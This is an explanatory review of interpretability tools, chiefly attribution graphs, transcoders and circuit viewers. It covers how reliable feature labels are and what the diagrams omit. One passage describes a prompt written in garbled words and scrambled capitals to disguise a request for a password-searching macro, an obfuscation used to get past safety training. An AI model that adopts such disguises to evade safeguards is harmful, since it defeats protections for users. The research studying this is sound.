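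Colour has no fixed meaning, even within one paper. When Ameisen and colleagues plot the strongest weights of a feature, green bars are positive and purple negative. In their schematic of an addition problem, light brown marks the path that computes the last digit and dark brown marks a path that estimates the size of the sum. In their experiments, an orange outline marks the boxes they expected a change to affect. Of these colours, only the green and purple don't depend on the researchers' interpretation.

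CircuitKIT, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, draws heads, MLPs or single neurons instead of transcoder features. In its example diagram, larger nodes have higher attribution scores and more opaque lines have higher edge scores. Colour shows the type of component according to the caption, but importance according to the paper's text, so the legend is worth checking before interpreting a colour.

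In CircuitKIT, a reader can hide weaker lines with a slider, compare circuits from different methods, tasks or random seeds, and add or remove nodes and lines by hand. Seth and colleagues chose a small five-layer model for the printed example because its diagram is easy to read on paper. A larger model's diagram would be much more crowded.

There are two viewers for OpenAI's sparse models. SourcePulse's *circuit_sparsity by openai* describes one of them, OpenAI's own dashboard, where users select a model, a dataset, a pruning run and a limit on the number of nodes. The dashboard then plots which parts belong to the circuit and how active and important they are. Like the threshold in an attribution graph, the node limit determines how much of the circuit the user sees.

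The other viewer, on Neuronpedia, covers only the MLPs and shows one neuron at a time. The selected neuron is in the middle, and vertical lines show the residual stream entries it reads from and writes to. Other neurons that use the same entries appear at the sides. Position therefore shows how each element relates to the selected neuron, rather than which token it belongs to. Lin and colleagues warn that this viewer has not been fully validated.

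In these sparse models, negative activations have meanings too, so the viewer shows separate example texts for them. One neuron is most positive on the Python keyword "for" and most negative on the function name "sorted", so a single label would leave out one of its two meanings.

Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes, so they can print all of it, and they write in the caption that they "omit no detail". Nobody has to choose how to group the nodes or simplify the drawing, as they would with an attribution graph.

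### The choices behind a diagram

The viewer can calculate and display the lines, but people still make the decisions that shape the published diagram.

| Decision | What the software provides | Example of a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target token | The most likely next tokens, up to ten | Ameisen and colleagues traced only "DAG" |
| Threshold | A default of 80% for nodes | Hanna and colleagues' links use 60% for Dallas and 70% for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan |
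| Pinned nodes | Each node's strongest connections | Hanna and colleagues pinned 26 nodes for Dallas |
| Grouping | Example texts and labels for single features | Hanna and colleagues put six nodes in "Texas" |
| Graph to publish | Links for saving and sharing | Ameisen and colleagues used a different model for addition |

The last choice is the hardest to see from the diagram itself. Ameisen and colleagues studied most of their examples in the 18-layer model, but for 36 + 59 they showed a graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku because the patterns were clearer. They disclose this and compare the two models in an appendix. They also put "calc:" before the sum because the 18-layer model was much better at addition with it. These choices are sensible for explaining a method, but they mean the published graphs are not a random sample of what the viewer produces.

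Lindsey and colleagues report that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the summer of 2025. The site lists only a selection in its public menus, including graphs from Anthropic's papers and from circuit-tracer. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) invites other researchers to request that their graphs be added.

### Which models and prompts the tools support

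Neuronpedia could generate graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B by November 2025. In April 2026 it added graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, still gives April 2026 as the date of the Circuit Tracer's latest update. Researchers can also upload graphs made elsewhere, so the site can display graphs of models for which it can't generate them.

When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens and did not yet support steering on that model. Lin said the limit would rise soon. For prompts longer than 16 tokens, an "Expand" button spreads out the graph so the user can scroll sideways. This makes individual nodes easier to click, but the user can no longer see the whole graph at once.

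People who run the library on their own hardware can use it with more models. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0, from May 2026, lists Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. This package comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, so the original library may support different models.

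Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of graphics memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They don't give a maximum prompt length for the library, but longer prompts activate more features, and doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of entries in the table of connections between them. Users can limit how many features the library traces, and the default limit is 7,500.

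## How reliable are the labels, and how well do readers judge them?

The labels in a circuit diagram are guesses about what each feature does, based on the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to, and each kind of evidence can be misleading.

The texts show where a feature is active, but often not why. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe a Gemma-2-2B feature that peaks on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it looks like a detector for that word. They tested it on five more prompts and named it "Say (capital)", because its strongest activation, about 63, comes on "the" just before "capital city". But it also reaches 26 on the "is" before "Austin", and 21 on the "the" before "seat of government". The feature may respond before any mention of a capital,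 in which case the name is too narrow.

The list of promoted tokens shows only a feature's direct effect on the next token. Arora and colleagues, whose ADAG software groups and describes neurons, call this kind of evidence locally biased, because a neuron may depend on words much earlier in the text and may affect words much later. They traced which tokens had activated 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

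Naming a feature by its connections can make the argument circular. Suppose a reader names a feature "say D_" because it has a strong line to "say DAG". The diagram then shows "say D_" leading to "say DAG", which looks like a sensible step, but the reader chose the name to fit that connection.

### Checking labels on addition

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also found many mistakes in their own labels when they studied addition, where they could check them.

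There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers could run every sum and plot a feature's activation for each pair. On this task, the plot describes the feature completely. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 pairs, and a feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would be active on only 100.

When they looked only at ordinary texts, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. The mistake is easy to make because every correct sum that activates the feature has an answer ending in 5. Sums like 2 + 3 and 7 + 8 would expose the mistake, since they also end in 5 but don't activate the feature. A reader who sees only texts that activate the feature won't see these sums.

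The mistake would also make an intermediate step in the diagram look like the result of the calculation, because the "6 + 9" feature feeds the features for the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues had trouble with other number features too. Some respond to numbers of roughly a certain size, and it was hard to tell from the texts how close to that size a number had to be. Other features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but those inputs may just have been common in the dataset. The researchers expect the problem to be much worse for things like refusals, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features. Nobody can list every possible refusal and plot a feature's activation on each.

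They say that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. That seems right for the broad outline. If the "6 + 9" feature were mislabeled, a reader could still see that one path deals with the last digit, but would misunderstand how.

### When no feature matches the concept

Sometimes an accurate label has to be narrower than the reader wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. But each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger transcoders tended to be more specific than those in smaller ones.

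A transcoder with few features may have one for a broad concept, while a larger transcoder has several for narrower versions of it. This is called feature splitting. Each narrow feature may make sense, for instance as one context in which people write "during". But labelling a box "say during" based on only one of these features would suggest a general mechanism that the transcoder doesn't contain.

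A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in the general features. Suppose a transcoder has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a text about New York, but the sparsity penalty increases with each active feature. The penalty is lower if the New York feature also produces the "US city" part of the output and the general feature stays at zero. If the same happens with Los Angeles, the general feature ends up representing US cities except New York and Los Angeles, the example Ameisen and colleagues give.

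A label for such a feature is likely to be wrong in a way that readers can't see from the feature's top texts. Those texts might mention Chicago, Houston and Phoenix, so "US cities" would seem a good name. The diagram for a prompt about New York would then have no "US cities" box, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented New York as a US city.

Smaller transcoders split features less, but they also capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think a better solution would be a hierarchy of both broad and narrow features. Other researchers have proposed sparse autoencoders with similar hierarchies.

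### For and against grouping by hand

For now, researchers mostly handle splitting by manually grouping related features into a supernode. The argument for grouping them is that a single prompt usually depends on only one aspect of a feature, like the initial D of "Digital" in the acronym graph. Separate boxes for the three "Digital" features would have added detail to that diagram without explaining the answer any better. Ameisen and colleagues also argue that a single feature is often only part of a component of the mechanism, so the group may be closer to what the model uses.

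The same researchers call the grouping process "inherently somewhat subjective". Since the grouping depends on the claim they want to make, the boxes can't count as independent evidence for that claim. The researchers don't measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to check whether the groups are sensible.

Grouping features also makes it harder to compare prompts. The diagrams for two prompts may each have a box called "say during", yet the boxes may share no features because different narrow features were active. The matching names can lead readers to think that the model used the same mechanism twice, but the features don't establish this. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" also hide differences within a single group, because features at different depths may do different jobs.

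Annotating graphs by hand is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate one graph fully. Several groups have therefore tried to automate the work, and each judges the results in its own way.

### Testing groups by swapping them

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, sorts a graph's features by how they respond to four or five probes, which are prompts that a language model writes to resemble the original but with different content. The software records where each feature peaks and applies fixed rules. If a feature peaks on the same content word nearly every time, the software names it after that word. If it peaks on words like "is" and "the" and is in layer 7 or later, the software labels it a "say" feature and names it after a nearby content word. Two more rules cover features that respond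 to several related words and features whose responses are spread out. Features with the same role and name form a group.

This design lets anyone look up which rule put a feature in a group. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a set of pilot circuits and did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds change.

They score the groups by using them to change the model's answer. Starting from a prompt about a city in another state, they suppress the features for that state and amplify those for Texas. If the answer changes to "Austin", the swap has worked. They tried this from each of the other 49 states:

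| Features amplified for Texas | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Groups from probe prompting | 40 |
| Groups made by people | 38 |
| Most influential features, ignoring groups | 6 at best |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

The comparison with random features is strong evidence that the groups contain features relevant to their names. The comparison with people is less informative, partly because only Dallas had a human-made diagram, so the features to suppress always came from the software. The human diagram also had only 21 features in five groups, while the automatic one had 458 in eight. Doing nearly as well with so few features is arguably the better result for a diagram.

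The test can't show that every feature in a group belongs there. If five features in a group of 100 are enough to produce "Austin", the swap will succeed whatever the other 95 do. The success rates are also presumably higher than they would be for a single intervention planned in advance. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The random features got the same search, so the advantage over them is real.

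Over all pairs of states, 72.8% of the swaps worked. The rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. With random features, it stayed below 8% on all four tasks. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the failures come from the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

ADAG gives each neuron two profiles. One shows how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. ADAG then groups neurons that are similar in both profiles.

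Arora and colleagues combine the two similarities by setting negative values to zero and taking the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions get a combined similarity of zero, so they are unlikely to share a box. On prompts about state capitals, this method nearly eliminated groups with directly opposing effects. The researchers must still choose the number of groups, and they used 64 for these prompts.

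One language model then describes each group, and a second model, the simulator, predicts the group's profiles from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. For example, if the description is "Texas cities", the simulator should predict high values on "Dallas" and low ones on "capital".

Arora and colleagues compared the software with an expert on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. Both described the groups from the same information. For the tokens that activate a group, the expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average and the software's 0.77. For the tokens a group promotes, the expert's scored 0.65 and the software's 0.81. But the software's score for each group was the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage. The simulator is also a language model, and may work better with descriptions written by other language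 models.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why a good prediction score is not enough. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. It gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers to the unmodified prompt. They then switched off or doubled each group of neurons and sampled 50 answers each time:

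| Automatic label | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, since the model gave far more harmful advice without it. Two other groups had the opposite effect to what their labels suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their rate. Arora and colleagues think the group called "urgent medication reminders" is actually responsible for following instructions in general.

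The labels may still describe the profiles accurately, because the profiles cover only the words of the prompt and the candidates for the first token of the answer, while the experiment evaluated whole answers. But a reader who sees "medication safety deflection" on a diagram will naturally assume that the group makes the model safer.

### Having a language model annotate the whole graph

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini performs every step. It describes each feature from five texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

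They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. A language model wrote a description of each group based on the descriptions of its features. In two separate tests, another model had to use the group's description to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group, and the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

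| Groups made by | Right feature picked | Right texts picked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

Groups made by people and by the software do about equally well on texts. The software's lead on features is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 mini groups features with similar descriptions, and such groups score higher on the test. People also consider where features are active and what they connect to, which the test doesn't measure. The wrong alternatives were ungrouped features from the same graph, which are probably easier to rule out when the software has already grouped everything relevant. The test didn't use the names people gave their groups, since a language model wrote new descriptions for those groups too.

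More generally, such scores warrant caution because a label can fit the texts well even if the network has learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features can score about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one.

Patel and colleagues also tested whether their software found a group for a known intermediate step. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as that step and half with a country. The software found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it overlooked a relevant feature, and in the third, the pruned graph had no relevant feature.

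The labels worked less well for arithmetic, where they were too coarse to show the known structure. This is unsurprising, since GPT-5 mini used the same kind of evidence that had misled Ameisen and colleagues.

Rough labels may be good enough for deciding which graphs deserve a closer look, because a person checks those graphs before drawing any conclusion. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. They found two interesting. In one, the text describes a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

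### What people understand from a diagram

Tests of descriptions use a language model as the reader. Studies with people have often asked for opinions instead. In Kwon and colleagues' study of image circuits, for example, 33 people judged whether connections seemed appropriate, which is a different question from whether the network uses them.

Rawassizadeh and Sharma (2026), in *NeuroViz*, asked 31 graduate students to compare seven tools for visualising neural networks. Their own tool, NeuroViz, animates a small network during training, drawing neurons as boxes and weights as lines, but doesn't select a circuit. The students spent five to seven minutes with each tool, without set tasks, then filled in a questionnaire.

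NeuroViz had the highest usability rating, 81 out of 100, but its lead over TensorFlow Playground, which scored 78, was not statistically significant. It also had the highest trust rating, 4.2 out of 5. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks.

These results measure whether the students felt that they understood. Rawassizadeh and Sharma had them explore freely instead of measuring their performance on narrow tasks, so the study didn't test whether anyone could predict what a network would do or find a fault in it. People can feel confident about a diagram that is wrong. The label "Sums ending in 5" was clear, but it misled the experts who wrote it.

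The trust ratings may also reflect how much people liked a tool. Netron got the lowest rating, 3.6, although it only draws a model's layers and connections, which leaves little room for error. Students complained that it lacked interactivity and explanation.

A person could take the simulator's place in ADAG's prediction test. Addition would be a good first test because the right answers are known. A reader who sees a feature labelled "sum ends in 5" should expect it to be active on 7 + 8, while a reader who sees it labelled "6 + 9" should not, and the plot of all 10,000 sums shows which prediction is right. Deliberately giving some readers a wrong label would show whether the rest of the diagram helps them notice the error.

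## What does a diagram leave out?

A circuit diagram can have accurate labels and still omit the step a reader wants to understand. Attribution graphs leave things out in four main ways: pruning removes nodes, the transcoder doesn't reproduce everything the MLPs do, attention patterns go unexplained, and inactive features don't appear. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successful cases.

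### What pruning removes

Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much is lost in pruning. For each node that has incoming lines, they calculate the share of its input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. They then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Pruned nodes count as errors too, so the score falls as the graph gets smaller.

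This table adds completeness to the graph sizes given earlier for the International Advanced Security Group:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers completeness only slightly at first. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by only 0.04, but going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. At the default threshold, the graph leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained, and a graph that fits comfortably on a page leaves 42% unexplained.

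Researchers can also get a small graph by training a transcoder with fewer active features and pruning less. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared different mixtures of sparser training and pruning on GPT-2. They recommend training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. This gives a better explanation for the same number of nodes, but pruning still removes most of the active features.

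Published schematics are smaller still, and nobody knows how complete they are. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how fully their schematics explain the output, because the schematics often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring". In the graph for 36 + 59, for example, many features are active simply because the prompt is about maths, and many others promote numbers in general. These features are necessary, but they would play the same role for 21 + 45, so they don't explain why the answer is 95.

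Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to explain how the model chose the number. But a reader can't tell whether an omission is important, because the schematic doesn't show what was left out. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing graphs for a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features that appear in all of them. This would replace a personal judgement with a rule, but they left it for future work.

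### What the transcoder misses

Even an unpruned graph has gaps, because tracing backwards stops at every error node. The completeness score understates this problem, since it gives partial credit to a node whose inputs are mostly explained, even if the inputs one step further back are not.

A second measure, the replacement score, is stricter. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node, and the score is the share of total path strength that belongs to paths ending at tokens. For example, a token might feed one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output. If each supplies 80% of the next node's input and error nodes supply the rest, completeness is 0.8, because 80% of every node's input is explained, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

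Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for one example prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each kind of transcoder had 10 million features.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer and per-layer transcoders explain almost the same share of each node's input (0.80 and 0.78), so the large gap in their replacement scores probably comes from path length. On the capital-city analogy described earlier, paths averaged 2.3 lines with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each share to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement scores. This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

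The better of the two graphs still has 39% of its path strength starting at error nodes, so cross-layer transcoders only partly solve the problem. The model in this example is also small. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against about 11.5%), despite having three times as many features.

These errors are averages, and they are much larger on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, using garbled words in scrambled capitals, such as "TAhT SEaRChEs". Haiku refused. The graph has features related to refusal just before the reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features.

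They don't find this surprising, because the transcoder learned from ordinary text and the prompt looks nothing like it. But the failure matters because people disguise harmful requests to get them past a model's safety training, and a diagram would be most useful if it could show how the model had recognised such a request.

Missing features can also make a negative result hard to interpret. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems, and these were active before the line began. In the other half, the graph looks the same whether the model did not plan ahead or planned a word for which the transcoder has no feature.

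The obvious remedy is a larger transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features raised both scores substantially, but with diminishing returns. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent them from tracing important circuits. They tried two other remedies, with less success.

The first was a skip connection, a linear map from a transcoder's input to its output that runs alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. The linear map probably also passes on errors from earlier layers, which helps it match the MLP's output without explaining where that output came from.

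The second was to train the transcoders further so that the whole replacement model would predict the same next tokens as GPT-2. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. In both cases, a better imitation did not give a more complete graph. Graphs made of the model's own neurons have no error nodes, but they still freeze the attention patterns.

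### What was copied, but not why

Sometimes the main thing to explain is why a head attended to one position and not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features on the first "Sally" feed "say Sally" features and the output. The graph shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt, but not why it copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

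Researchers already had a better explanation for much smaller models, which have induction heads that attend to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word. An induction head at the second "Aunt" would attend to "Sally" because it came after the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph could be seen as a step backwards from this explanation.

The gap is more serious when the mechanism is hard to guess. Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph, the answer comes from the letter itself and from a feature that is active on the text after "(B)". Nothing in the graph explains how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that seem to be active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but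 much of the proposed mechanism was conjecture.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill this gap. They start from the attention score, which measures how well the query at one position matches the key at another. If each position's residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

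score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, bⱼ and vⱼ are the activation and vector of a feature at the key position, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The full sum also has terms for a constant bias and for reconstruction error. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A hundred features at each position would give 10,000 pairs for every head, so the software lists the largest contributions first.

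An ordinary attribution graph also doesn't show which heads to examine, because each line combines all the routes between two features. At each layer of GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, so five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting sparse autoencoder features at every layer. Each line then crosses only one layer of attention, and they can calculate how much each head contributed to it. However, effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear with this method, so this part of the explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

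For the Aunt Sally prompt, the method shows that the heads attended to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from the word before it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the relevant heads' input. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt instead.

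They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. Other heads apparently take over when some stop attending, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A diagram that shows only the heads used on the original prompt would leave out the heads that take over.

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to correct answers, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. They confirmed the role of the "correct answer" features by weakening them on option B and adding them to option A or C. This explained the attention, but when they tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, error nodes again hid the inputs from the question.

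Sometimes the information lies in which attention heads carry a signal. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between these inputs don't explain why the answers differ. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carries the signal when the colour fits and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

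These additions still don't fully explain an attention pattern, because the attention a position gets also depends on the other positions' scores. A position with a score of 3 gets most of the attention if the others score 0, but very little if one of them scores 8. The method gives scores for all positions, including negative contributions, but a person has to search them to find out why a head didn't attend somewhere else. Kamath and colleagues also ignored word order in the Aunt Sally example, although it probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

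Other researchers look for simpler descriptions of what makes a head attend. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify small sets of directions through which tokens pass the information that determines attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, such as parts for semantic categories.

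### Training the model to attend to less

Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate between every two positions in each attention head. A closed gate blocks all information from one position to the other. They trained existing models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. The training automatically put more weight on closing gates when the loss was below the target and less when it was above.

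Only 0.22% of the connections between positions stayed open in GPT-2 small, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Predictions were slightly worse, as the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo.

Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. In the sparse model, explaining 90% of a line took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. Calculating which heads and positions carried the lines in a graph took minutes instead of hours, because the software can skip closed gates, which contribute exactly nothing.

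With the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model explained 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The keys of those five heads depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", which shows that the word "opposite" affects where the heads attend. An ordinary attribution graph would omit this influence and show only a line from "large" to "small".

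The simpler diagram describes a model changed by extra training, which may have given GPT-2 a new way to choose "small" instead of making its old way easier to see. The two models' similar predictions don't rule this out. The approach is therefore more promising for people who can deploy the sparse model than for people who want to explain an existing one. It also hasn't been tested on attribution graphs for larger models, because Draye and colleagues found that training transcoders for OLMo-7B would take too much compute.

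### Features that stayed inactive

A feature can affect an answer by being inactive. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. But when the prompt is just the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without a conversation format, it continues with "Pickleball".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for the conversation format activate this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku outputs "Basketball".

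An ordinary graph for "Basketball" would miss this suppression because it includes only active features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the conversation features and −8 from the features for known people. The sum is −3, so the feature's activation is zero and it gets no box. The graph also omits the line for the −8, although without that input the feature's activation would be 5 and the answer might have been an apology.

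Researchers can add the missing box if they know which feature to add. The software can calculate the lines into an inactive feature as usual, because they depend on the earlier features' activations. But Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, and nearly all of them are inactive on any one prompt for reasons that don't matter.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin, but inactive or much weaker for Jordan. They then traced the inputs to these features on the Jordan prompt and found the suppression. This comparison works well when someone can think of a suitable second prompt, but it requires a guess about what might have happened instead. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it gives up some of the main advantage of the graphs, which is that researchers can explore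 them without a hypothesis.

Interventions mostly supported the explanation. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer the Jordan prompt, and most interventions had to be very strong compared with the original activations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

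The same circuit helps explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, Haiku eventually refused to answer. A graph of only the active features could show why the model produced that title, but not why it didn't refuse to answer.

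Ameisen and colleagues suggest a way to search for inactive features without a second prompt. Software could switch off active features one at a time and record which inactive ones become active. In the example with +5 and −8, switching off the features for known people would reveal the "can't answer" feature. The search would miss a feature that two others suppress independently, because either one alone could keep it inactive.

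Diagrams of the transcoder's fixed weights have the same problem if researchers scale the weights by how strongly two features are active together. A feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it, so the scaling removes the connection between them.

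## Does the model compute its output the way the diagram says?

A diagram can include every important feature and still get the steps wrong. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. The transcoders behind the two graphs were trained to reproduce the same MLP outputs, and both graphs lead to "Denmark". We therefore can't tell from the activations or the answer which graph is closer to what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues add that a transcoder could reproduce its training data perfectly but still have learned a different function from the MLPs, and so might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

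### A feature that the model does not have

Olah shows how a transcoder can compute an output differently from the model it imitates. His example model takes the absolute value of each number in a list, which two ReLUs per number can do exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When he trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly the right ReLUs. When he made a single list, three ones followed by zeros, account for 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises this list and outputs all three ones at once.

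The original model processes this list like any other. The transcoder memorised it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. Olah found that such features depend on how often the list is repeated and how strong the penalty is.

The difference shows up when the list changes slightly. Suppose the extra feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (1, 0.5, 1), it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the model gives (1, 0.5, 1). A diagram of the transcoder would connect every input to every output, although each output in the model depends on only one input.

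As a remedy, Olah suggests Jacobian matching, which penalises the transcoder if its outputs respond to small input changes differently from the model's. This removed the memorised feature in his example but left some others slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

He also argues that transcoders can't diverge too far from the model's computation, because each one has to match the model's state after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. This argument is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for cross-layer ones. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match the output of every layer, but it can produce a late layer's output from features it found in much earlier layers, skipping the steps in between.

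### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

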